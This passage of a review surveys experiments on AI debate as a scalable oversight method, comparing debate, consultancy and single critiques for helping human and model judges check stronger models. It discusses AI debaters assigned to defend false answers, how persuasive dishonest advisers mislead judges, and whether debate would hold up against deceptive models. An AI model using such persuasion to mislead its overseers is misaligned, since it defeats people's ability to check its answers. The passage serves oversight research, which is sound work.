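(accuracy with help − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with the full text − unaided accuracy)

On these figures, debate recovers about 60 per cent of what the judge loses by not seeing the story, and consultancy about 13 per cent.

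Khan and colleagues also tested how the judge's accuracy changes as the debaters become more persuasive. They made 20 debaters from four language models by varying the number of candidate arguments and having some debaters revise their arguments after criticism. The debaters competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo and received Elo ratings, as chess players do. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time. Each debater also received separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers.

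Correct answers were easier to defend, and the advantage grew with the debater's overall rating. When each debater then faced a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate with the highly rated debaters. With consultants, however, greater persuasiveness reduced the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending the truth, so selecting persuasive arguments mostly improved their defence of falsehoods, whereas in a debate the opponent improves as well.

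A test with human judges used two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. The judges were less accurate than in any of the trials with GPT-4 models. Their accuracy was almost the same with either weak debater, although 139 Elo points separated the two in a model judge's ratings of persuasiveness, and only 62 separated the higher-rated one from GPT-4-Turbo. A model judge's rating of persuasiveness is therefore a poor guide to what persuades people.

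The debaters' developers had trained them to be honest, which may have made them worse at lying. On some other question sets, models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues could not prevent this by rewording the prompts. Concessions were rare in the story debates, where a long text and a plausible wrong answer gave the dishonest debater more material to argue from. The researchers still say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. They also chose arguments from a few candidates, which favors tricks that work on the judge far less strongly than training would.

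### Why the later studies succeeded

| | What the judge saw of the story | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | 67.7–71.7% | 72.3–74.0% with quotations only; 62.5–70.2% with the story alone |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for up to five minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotations only |
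| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | 88% | 78% with consultancy; 60% unaided |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | Quotations only | 76% | 54% with consultancy; 48% unaided |

(The ranges in the top row reflect different ways of picking the wrong answer, and the two-turn figures count abstentions as verdicts that were not correct.)

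Michael and colleagues give three reasons for their better result: their debates had no fixed length, the judge could question the debaters, and the expertise gap was larger. They argue that a debater who may face another round has more reason not to lie, because the opponent will have time to expose the lie.

Later evidence gives little support to the explanation based on debate length. Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds and still found a benefit, and their model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. All three comparisons used model judges, so extra rounds may still help people. Questions from the judge do not seem to be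 the explanation either, since Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask any.

The judges in 2022 could search the story themselves. Michael and colleagues suggest that these judges may have paid little attention to the arguments because they learned more from skimming the story than from the debaters. A judge who cannot open the story has to rely on the debaters.

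The debaters' skill probably matters too, although Michael and colleagues do not include it among their reasons. It would explain why GPT-4 failed as a debater in 2023 while a more carefully prompted successor did well. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly in 67 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Skill is a less convincing explanation for the 2022 results, because those writers were professionals and their arguments were mostly good.

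Khan and colleagues consider verified quotations essential when the source is hidden. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is correct, and the judge could not tell. But verification cannot account for the difference, because the judges in 2022 also had genuine quotations. In the one-turn study, they could click on a quotation to see it in context.

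Different comparison conditions may explain some of the difference between the 2022 results and the later ones. The 2022 studies compared debate with the same quotations presented without arguments, a demanding test that neither later study gave its human judges. One-turn debates did better than the story alone by one to five percentage points, so debate might have looked mildly helpful in 2022 if the researchers had left out the quotations-only condition.

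### Whether the gain is only the delivery of hidden text

A judge who knows only the question and two answers will benefit from almost any relevant passage, whoever supplies it. Kenton and colleagues object that such a judge is "artificially" limited, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from debate and how much from seeing some of the text.

Khan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this objection. They ran debates in which the debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or both, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge. The judge was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. This matches what Parrish and colleagues found with people two years earlier. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because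 people find them more natural to read, and did not test quotations alone on human judges. Of the 16 human judges they surveyed, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotations.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants quoted more of the hidden story than debaters did, 5.8 per cent against 3.5 per cent, but judges were still less accurate with consultants. The amount of text revealed therefore cannot explain why debate did better.

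The passages the judge sees seem to matter most. In 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get a key passage out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues attribute 74 per cent of their consultancy errors to the same problem. When a consultant offers no evidence against an answer, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage. On this evidence, much of debate's advantage over consultancy still comes from showing the judge hidden text, though it is text that a dishonest adviser would have held back.

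Michael and colleagues defend hiding the text because they think it resembles the task of judging AI systems that know far more than we do. Debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story, too little to reconstruct the plot, and Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that judges relied on the exchange itself. Khan and colleagues give more practical reasons. When they tried debates with no hidden text, the models of the time gained nothing. A judge who already knows the material can ignore the debate, so hiding the story forces the judge to use it. It also lets researchers use their best model as the judge. Both groups accept that access to information is only one kind of expertise gap.

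This is a good defence of hidden text as a way to study debate, but it leaves open whether debate helps someone who has the source. A referee who cannot obtain the raw recordings would benefit from a critic who has them and points to the excluded animal, even though the benefit would come from the data rather than from clever argument. The biologist who has the mouse paper would do better to read the methods section. She is closer to the judges in the 2022 studies, who had the text but little time. They benefited from being shown the relevant passages but not from the arguments, though they were ordinary readers and the texts were stories.

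### What later work has changed

Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different set of models and two more tasks that hide an article from the judge, one based on graduate-level science questions. Debate again beat both consultancy and the unaided baseline, except with the weakest model judge, which did no better with debate than unaided. But every judge was most accurate when it could read the article. The experiment had no human judges.

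Persuasiveness had a smaller effect on judges' accuracy than Khan and colleagues had reported. Stronger debaters still made verdicts on the hidden-text tasks slightly more accurate, but choosing the best of four candidate arguments raised a debater's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the original finding may not extend far beyond QuALITY.

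In the version of the experiment where the AI chose its side, it picked the correct answer in 88 per cent of the hidden-text questions, and judges were more accurate with a single consultant than with a debate. The consultant's advantage came from the questions it got right. When it was wrong, the judge usually believed it, whereas a debate gave the judge a much better chance of noticing the error. The better method therefore depends on how often the consultant is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

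*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* goes beyond selecting arguments and trains the debaters to win. On the harder reading questions, the model judge was right 65.7 per cent of the time after a debate and 56.7 per cent after a single consultancy. Much of that difference disappeared when the judge read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's work. Accuracy in that condition was 62.0 per cent on the harder questions and 82.2 per cent on the easier ones, almost the same as the 82.5 per cent for debate on the easier questions. Most of the benefit here seems to come from hearing both sides, and only a little from the debaters' replies to each other.

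The debaters in all these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models should be better at finding the decisive passage, but also at defending a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues warn that their results may be partly due to dishonest debaters missing the best strategies. Khan and colleagues recommended retrying debates without hidden text once stronger models were available. Carro and colleagues have since done so with human judges, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters.

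## Experiments in which the judge lacks the specialist knowledge

When nobody hides a text from the judge, debaters can help only by knowing more than the judge or reasoning better. This is harder to test on people than debate about a hidden story, because some participants already know the answer and others are sure of the wrong one. Carro and colleagues therefore chose subjects that most people know little about, and recorded what each participant believed before the debate.

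### Lay judges on ten scientific topics

The topics include supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, quantum computers and planets outside the solar system. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general claim as well as the pairs of specific statements. The false general claim about supersonic aircraft is that nobody has managed to build one that flies reliably. One specific pair is about American policy in the 1970s. In the true version, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. In the false version, the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest when supersonic travel proved unviable. People who believe the false general claim will tend to pick the false version. Across the human experiments, general and specific answers matched about 67 per cent of the time.

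Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair for three rounds. On the policy question, the honest debater pointed out that the airliner Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and that a 1973 American ban kept it off profitable routes across the country. The dishonest debater argued that a government cannot ban something that does not work yet.

The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific, a website that supplies study participants. They kept 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and divided them among five experiments. About half the participants in each experiment held the false general belief. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy and was told not to look anything up.

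In the simplest experiment, 92 judges answered the same specific question before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = .028), with 19 judges moving from the wrong answer to the right one and four moving the other way. Consultancy, in which a judge talks to a single adviser, had no such effect. Among 80 judges, 16 corrected a wrong answer and 18 abandoned a right one, so accuracy went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent, although the judges became more confident.

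Most of the improvement came from judges who started with the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, compared with a rise from 62 to 70 per cent for those who started with the true one. But 25 of the 45 judges with the false belief still chose the false statement after reading a debate in which a capable model argued against it for three rounds.

A final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is also not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and well below the 84 to 88 per cent that human judges reached in the best story debates. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so their final scores differed by only nine points, a gap that samples of this size could easily produce by chance.

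Two of the other experiments provide a partial check, because participants read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent in one group and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent in the other, but neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. Ten percentage points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than sixteen.

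Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges had learned something about the topic or had only picked up the answer to one question. They gave 89 people a debate on one pair of statements and then asked about a different pair from the same topic. Someone who had read about American policy, for example, might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The judges scored 50.56 per cent on a question before the debate and 58.43 per cent on the new one afterwards. These scores come from different questions, so the difference between them does not measure improvement. The researchers compared the final score with guessing and found no significant difference. The result is compatible with either some learning that carries over to related questions or none.

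### How hard the questions were

The dishonest debaters had a difficult job in these debates. Each debater had to keep to one general stance, so whoever defended the false statement about American policy also had to argue that supersonic airliners did not work. A dishonest adviser without that constraint could admit that Concorde flew and lie about a detail of the policy instead, which would be harder for a lay judge to catch.

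The researchers say that their questions are simple in structure and difficult only because of their content. A judge who learns that Concorde carried passengers can immediately tell which statement is more likely, but the biologist with the mouse paper may have all the relevant facts and still not know what follows from them. These experiments mostly test whether debate can supply missing facts, and provide much less evidence about whether it can make up for missing skills.

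The researchers based the statements on sources such as NASA's web pages, and no specialist checked them. Some are imprecise. By the honest debater's own dates, the American ban came three years before Concorde's first commercial service, so it is not obvious that there was an "existing market" to constrain. The experiment also counts as true the claim that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which a tissue engineer might dispute. Lay judges would seldom notice these problems, but a specialist who did could be marked wrong. Repeating the experiment with specialist judges will require a more careful answer key.

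### Model judges without a hidden text

Carro and colleagues had AI models answer before and after reading the same debates. Only one of the six models below became significantly more accurate.

| Model judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes, better |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
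| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, worse |

The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so debate could add little and could still persuade them to abandon a correct answer. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments.

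To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to adopt either the true or the false general claim. This lowered the larger models' accuracy before the debate to between 50 and 54 per cent. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent and GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent, both significant gains. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve, and when it was assigned the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer authentically from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its assigned view may just be following the first instruction.

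Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85 per cent of the time without a debate, whereas the human judges were right only 58 per cent of the time with one. Although debate is meant for cases in which nobody can assume that the model's answer is honest or correct, a person who wanted the right answer to one of these questions would have done better to ask the model.

Kenton and colleagues had already found mixed results for model judges in 2024. They ran debates on five sets of questions that involved no article hidden from the judge, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. Debate was more accurate than consultancy, as it had been with hidden articles. Compared with answering alone, however, debate helped only GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037). The slight difference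 for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not significant, and both the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did worse after a debate.

The graduate-level questions came from GPQA, a very difficult set of science questions, which Kenton and colleagues used in two ways. In one, the debaters had an article that explained the answer and the judge did not. In the other, nobody had an article, so the debaters' only advantage was the science they knew or could work out. This kept the questions the same while changing the kind of expertise gap. As a group, the tasks with hidden articles showed a clear benefit over the unaided baseline, while the tasks without them showed little or none.

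Stronger debaters made verdicts slightly more accurate on the tasks where the article was hidden from the judge. On tasks without an article, the judge's accuracy hardly depended on which model was debating. Kenton and colleagues think this may be because a judge who can see the whole question relies less on the debaters. They also suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly. If so, some of the failures are due more to the judges' training than to debate.

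Carro and colleagues compare their results with these and propose that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debater is neither very small nor very large. This would explain why Gemma-3-4B did badly, and perhaps why Claude Sonnet 4, which is closely related to the debaters, gained nothing. It fits GPT-5.2 less well, because that model improved despite being newer than Claude Sonnet 4 and probably closer in ability to the debaters. The human judges also improved, though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the widest. Carro and colleagues call the idea tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

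### Claims on which judges already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the subject because they wanted judges with strong opinions. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people whose views on the disease matched the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. The judges evaluated 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o acted as debater or consultant, and the judges could question the AI systems in each of three rounds.

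The true claims do not all seem to favour the mainstream side of the wider controversy. For example, homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks, but a person who firmly believes in masks might reject this claim because it sounds like an attack on masks. Before receiving any help, the mainstream judges were hardly more accurate than the sceptics.

| | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
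|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, true general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, false general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

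The table shows that debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. As a result, debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by only 4.7 points among sceptics, where the difference was not significant. Rahman and colleagues emphasise this comparison, which could wrongly suggest that debate works better on people with mainstream views.

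The mainstream judges did badly with a consultant mainly because they gave up correct answers. In 76 sessions, a mainstream judge began with the right answer and met a consultant who argued for the wrong one, and the judge kept the right answer in only 39.5 per cent of these. The sceptics kept it in 60.9 per cent of such sessions, perhaps because they were more willing to distrust an adviser who seemed authoritative. A statistical test did not confirm that prior belief changed the relative benefit of the two procedures (p = 0.13), so the difference may be due to chance.

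As in the earlier experiments, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The published figures allow an estimate of how judges would have done with a more reliable consultant. Judges were right in about 84 per cent of sessions when the consultant defended the right answer, and in about 37 per cent when the consultant defended a wrong one. At those rates, judges would have roughly matched their 70.1 per cent accuracy with debate if the consultant had been right 70 per cent of the time. They would have reached about 79 per cent if the consultant had been right 90 per cent of the time. The estimate is rough because real advisers make most of their mistakes on hard questions, where the judge is also weakest.

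Model judges in this study did as well as people or better. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69.8 per cent after debates, and 78.5 per cent when the researchers gave it the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of a human participant and let the debaters see them. Rahman and colleagues also tested model judges on claims about climate change. On the COVID-19 claims, every kind of judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy, which contrasts with the results for Claude Sonnet 4 in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

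### The case against simple aids

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, compared help from an AI system with simply believing the system. They told participants that the system, unlike the consultants in the earlier experiments, was usually but not always correct. In two experiments, neither of the aids they tested produced an overall advantage.

Recchia and colleagues began by re-examining the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model answered exam and reading questions better than the people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped. If so, longer conversations might produce better answers. On the exam questions, Recchia and colleagues found the opposite. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before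 an incorrect one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise believed the model. In an invented example, a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions with four options each, and would get about 55 right by guessing the rest. A model that gets 65 right, and is as accurate on the questions she knows as on those she doesn't, will answer about 39 of the other 60 correctly. If she relies on the model only for those 60, she will get about 79 right, which beats both scores even though she never found a mistake in the model's reasoning.

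The judge can improve on the model's answers only as long as she knows things that the model does not. If a later model gets 95 of 100 questions right, including all 40 that she knows, she cannot improve its answers or tell which five are wrong. The early success of sandwiching would then be weak evidence about how well people can supervise stronger systems.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People probably talk longer about questions they find difficult, and they would be less accurate on those whatever strategy they used. The explanation also does not cover the reading questions, where the length of the conversation made no difference. The participants had five minutes for a long story, so few of them would have known the answer beforehand. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy probably contributed to the result on the exam questions.

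### Two experiments with an adviser who is usually right

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues wanted questions to which lay people could contribute almost nothing, so they used questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives the details.

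The smaller experiment had 192 participants, who each answered four questions with the help of GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right for three of the four. Half of the participants also read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers, with no replies, and then questioned the model as they liked. Participants were right 55 per cent of the time unaided, 69 per cent with the model, and 73 per cent with the model and the two arguments. The difference between the last two scores was not significant, and both were below the 75 per cent that participants would have scored by accepting every answer from the model.

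The opposing arguments did seem to help when the model's own answer was wrong. In those cases, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not (p < .001), and there was no sign that they made more mistakes when the model was right. Recchia and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so the finding needs repeating. But Kenton and colleagues had found that model judges were also better at detecting a wrong answer when a second debater argued against it. For a supervisor who worries mainly about occasional serious errors, this improvement could matter more than the overall score.

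Some of the participants' successes did not come from their own judgement. In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer even though the model had first given a wrong one. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer itself and argued for it. In another 40, the participant caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways. The researchers doubt that looking for contradictions will work on a more capable model that can keep a false story consistent.

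Participants in the main experiment had far more time. The 106 participants, all British freelancers, worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to check its answer.

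The lists did not help. People who received them were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those who did not. After sixteen hours of research, both groups were about as accurate as they would have been if they had always agreed with GPT-4. The lists may have failed partly because many of the suggestions were poor. For the questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, specialists judged that only 39 per cent of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a lay person towards the right answer.

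Recchia and colleagues put much of the blame on confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports one's existing views. On average, doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had concluded that the answer must be right because they found nothing to contradict it. That is weak evidence in an unfamiliar field, where a person may not recognise a contradiction. The research still helped somewhat, since participants moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right.

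Another ten people did the same task using only web searches, without seeing any AI answers. They were right 73 per cent of the time, the same as the people with AI help. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, but the result makes it harder to attribute the main participants' accuracy to the AI system.

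None of this tests debate directly. A list of research questions contains no opposing case, and two arguments without replies resemble the procedure that had already failed to help readers in 2022. Recchia and colleagues say that their results reveal little about stronger methods. More seriously, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with a scalable oversight method than with a leading AI model that simply gave and defended its own answer. Carro and colleagues' experiment does not fill that gap, because its consultants argued for assigned answers rather than their own.

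### Why the results disagree

The results disagree much less when they are compared against the same baseline. Lay judges became more accurate after a debate in the experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues. Recchia and colleagues' participants also became more accurate once they could consult an AI system, with or without opposing arguments, but they were no more accurate than the system itself. Whether debate "works" depends on whether the alternative is no help, an adviser who is wrong half the time, or an adviser who is usually right.

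The judges also differed in how much they already knew. Someone who has never heard that mirror-image molecules exist can learn much more from a debate than a model that already answers nine questions in ten correctly. Carro and colleagues cite similar results by Elasky and colleagues, who found no benefit on programming and logic tasks when the critic had no advantage over the judge. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the debaters had wider knowledge than the judges and were also given reference material on each claim to cite, so the study combines two expertise gaps.

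In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, participants saw the AI system's answer before they began to check it. In the debates run by the other two groups, the same model argued both sides, so judges had no single AI answer to side with. This may have protected them from deferring too much to the AI. A reviewer can easily lose this protection, for example by asking a chatbot to assess a paper before reading a debate about it.

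The debaters also changed. Recchia and colleagues used models from 2023, Rahman and colleagues GPT-4o, and Carro and colleagues a model from late 2025. Better debaters might explain why lay people can now learn from a debate without a hidden text. But the questions changed too, from surgery and the law of evidence to facts about Concorde and quantum computers. Deciding whether a statement falls under an exception to the hearsay rule takes legal skill, and two lawyers arguing about it may leave a lay judge as uncertain as before. Comparing these studies cannot separate the effect of stronger debaters from that of easier questions.

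The rules about outside sources may matter just as much. Carro and colleagues told their judges not to look anything up, which was necessary to measure what the debate contributed. But a web search would take a minute to answer one of their questions, whether the James Webb Space Telescope has confirmed the discovery of a planet outside the solar system. A reviewer is free to search, and in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the ten people who worked without AI did as well by searching as those who had an adviser.

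## Which part of a debate helps the judge

A debate gives the judge a case for each answer, specific criticisms of both, and a reason to check something. Most of the experiments described so far tested all three together, so they provide little evidence about which part a reviewer needs. If one good criticism is enough, she can skip most of the reading.

### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debates with and without some of their parts, using AI models in every role. A proposer answers a question, a critic reviews the answer, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The critic has no assigned side, so it can endorse an answer it assesses as correct. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer.

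The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. In each puzzle, the model has to work out a rule from a few example grids and then produce a new grid with every cell right.

The judge read the answer alone, the answer with the proposer's defence, the answer with the critic's opening message, or a full debate with two rounds of speeches. The second condition is a consultancy, but the consultant defends its own answer instead of an assigned one, which makes the comparison fairer.

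Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, because a judge who approves everything can look accurate. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of answers that rightly received the verdict, FP the number that wrongly received it, and FN the number that should have received it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If three-quarters of the answers are correct, a judge who approves them all has an accuracy of 75 per cent but a macro-F1 of 43 per cent.

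Debate beat consultancy clearly in three of the five pairs of models and made no detectable difference in the other two.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (macro-F1 points) | Wrong answers the critic rejected | Correct answers the critic rejected | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 73% | 5% | 99% → 98% |
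| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 78% | 1% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 49% | 3% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 47% | 4% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 63% | 16% | 67% → 53% |

(The critics' rejection rates are calculated from the published counts. The last column covers only verdicts that were correct.)

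Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. In the first pair, wrong approvals fell from 16.0 to 8.7 per cent of all verdicts, while wrong rejections stayed at about 3.5 per cent. The critic could also help by agreeing that an answer was correct. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected many correct answers when it saw no arguments, and reading the critic's opening message made it 33 percentage points more likely to approve them.

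### When the criticism was useful

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help the judge. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The judge must also verify the criticism, since a judge who merely summarises it as testimony gains nothing.

The gpt-oss pair failed on both counts. Its judge rejected about 60 per cent of the wrong answers by itself, while its critic rejected only 47 per cent, so the judge had little to learn from it. The judge also checked much less once a critic was present, often repeating what the other models had written instead of tracing the program.

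Two programs show the difference. The first had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. The sum is smallest when every other node hangs directly from the root, which gives n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1, but the program rejected only sums below n. A judge who saw no criticism retraced the sample inputs and approved it. When the critic pointed out the correct lower bound, the judge derived it again, tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the smallest possible sum was 5, and rejected the program.

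The second program, from the gpt-oss pair, gave the wrong output for n = 0. The critic pointed this out, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge's table of checks included a special rule for zero. The program contained no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99 per cent confidence. The biologist would make a similar mistake if she ruled on the critic's point about a missing term without opening the methods section.

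The experiment cannot show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and the two that failed one condition also failed the other. The evidence about checking comes from another AI model's classifications of the judges' reasoning, and no person has yet verified a sample of them.

A stronger judge gained less from debate. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pair with the model that also served as the critic, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge scored higher than the weaker one after a consultancy, but about the same after a debate. The advantage also depended on the wording of the instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, which lowered the weaker judge's score when there was no critic. With simpler instructions, debate's advantage was 7.3 points for the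 weaker judge and a non-significant 1.9 for the stronger one.

In the three successful pairs, a judge who had read the criticism scored within three points of the critic. The judge would therefore have done about as well by adopting the critic's verdict, as Recchia and colleagues' participants would have by deferring to the AI system. A judge's own check may still help protect against a critic who tries to deceive, but these critics were not instructed to do so.

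### Removing the rebuttals

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening message. In the three successful pairs, full debates and debates without rebuttals led to the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The judge in the first pair scored 83.3 with rebuttals and 84.6 without them. In the weakest pair, rebuttals changed 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but did not improve the judge's performance.

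A second argument seems to help the judge when it gives a reason to doubt the first. More text from the proposer's side was not a substitute for the critic. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues tried two consultants, each defending its own answer without seeing the other's work. This made no significant difference with the stronger Qwen judge and made the weaker one less accurate. In the earlier self-play experiment, two separate consultants did provide much of the benefit of a debate, but they had to defend opposite answers.

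In their plain-language account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest that the useful combination is an answer, one independent critique and a judge. They recommend testing the critic and judge on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on them, and reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the objections.

Replies may matter more when the judge cannot work through the whole argument. A model judging a short program can trace all of it, so a single hint may be enough. In the invented debate about 200 cells from four mice, the biologist learned only in the third round that she needed the page describing the injections. A better opening criticism could have cited that page and saved her two rounds, but the critic would have had to anticipate the defender's reply.

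### A simple model of critic and judge

A simple model shows why the judge's check matters as much as the critic's skill. Suppose the critic finds the flaw in a flawed claim with probability h and raises a false objection to a sound claim with probability f. The judge rules correctly on an objection with probability v, whether it is real or false. She accepts the claim unless she upholds an objection.

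On a flawed claim, the judge reaches the right verdict only if the critic finds the flaw (probability h) and she recognises it (probability v), so her accuracy is hv. On a sound claim, she goes wrong only if the critic raises a false objection (probability f) and she believes it (probability 1 − v), so her accuracy is 1 − f(1 − v).

As an illustration, take h = 0.8 and f = 0.3:

| Judge's chance of ruling correctly on an objection | Accuracy on flawed claims | Accuracy on sound claims |
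|---|---|---|
| v = 0.9 | 72% | 97% |
| v = 0.5 | 40% | 85% |

A judge with v = 0.5 judges objections no better than chance. Giving her a perfect critic (h = 1) would raise her accuracy on flawed claims only from 40 to 50 per cent. Keeping the original critic but raising v to 0.9 would raise it to 72 per cent.

Whether such a judge should use the critic depends on how common flaws are. If one claim in five is flawed, accepting everything is right 80 per cent of the time. Using the critic raises accuracy to 92 per cent when v = 0.9 but lowers it to 76 per cent when v = 0.5. The two policies are equally accurate at v = 0.6, where she wrongly rejects as many sound claims as she catches flawed ones. Catching a flaw may still matter more than avoiding a wrong rejection, for example when a supervisor is approving a drug dose.

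In the model, assigning the two sides also lowers the judge's accuracy on sound claims. Somebody always argues against the sound claim, so f = 1 and the judge's accuracy on such claims is v. With v = 0.9, it falls from 97 to 90 per cent. A critic who is free to agree spares the judge many unnecessary decisions, but may also let some flawed claims pass.

Real judges, unlike this one, find some flaws by themselves, may be better at recognising real objections than at dismissing false ones, and may favour objections that match their prior beliefs. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, most critics rarely raised false objections, so failing to notice a real flaw was the bigger problem. However, a false objection can be persuasive. One critic traced a correct program but left out a step that updated a counter, then repeated the same faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission.

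### Debaters who try to settle the dispute

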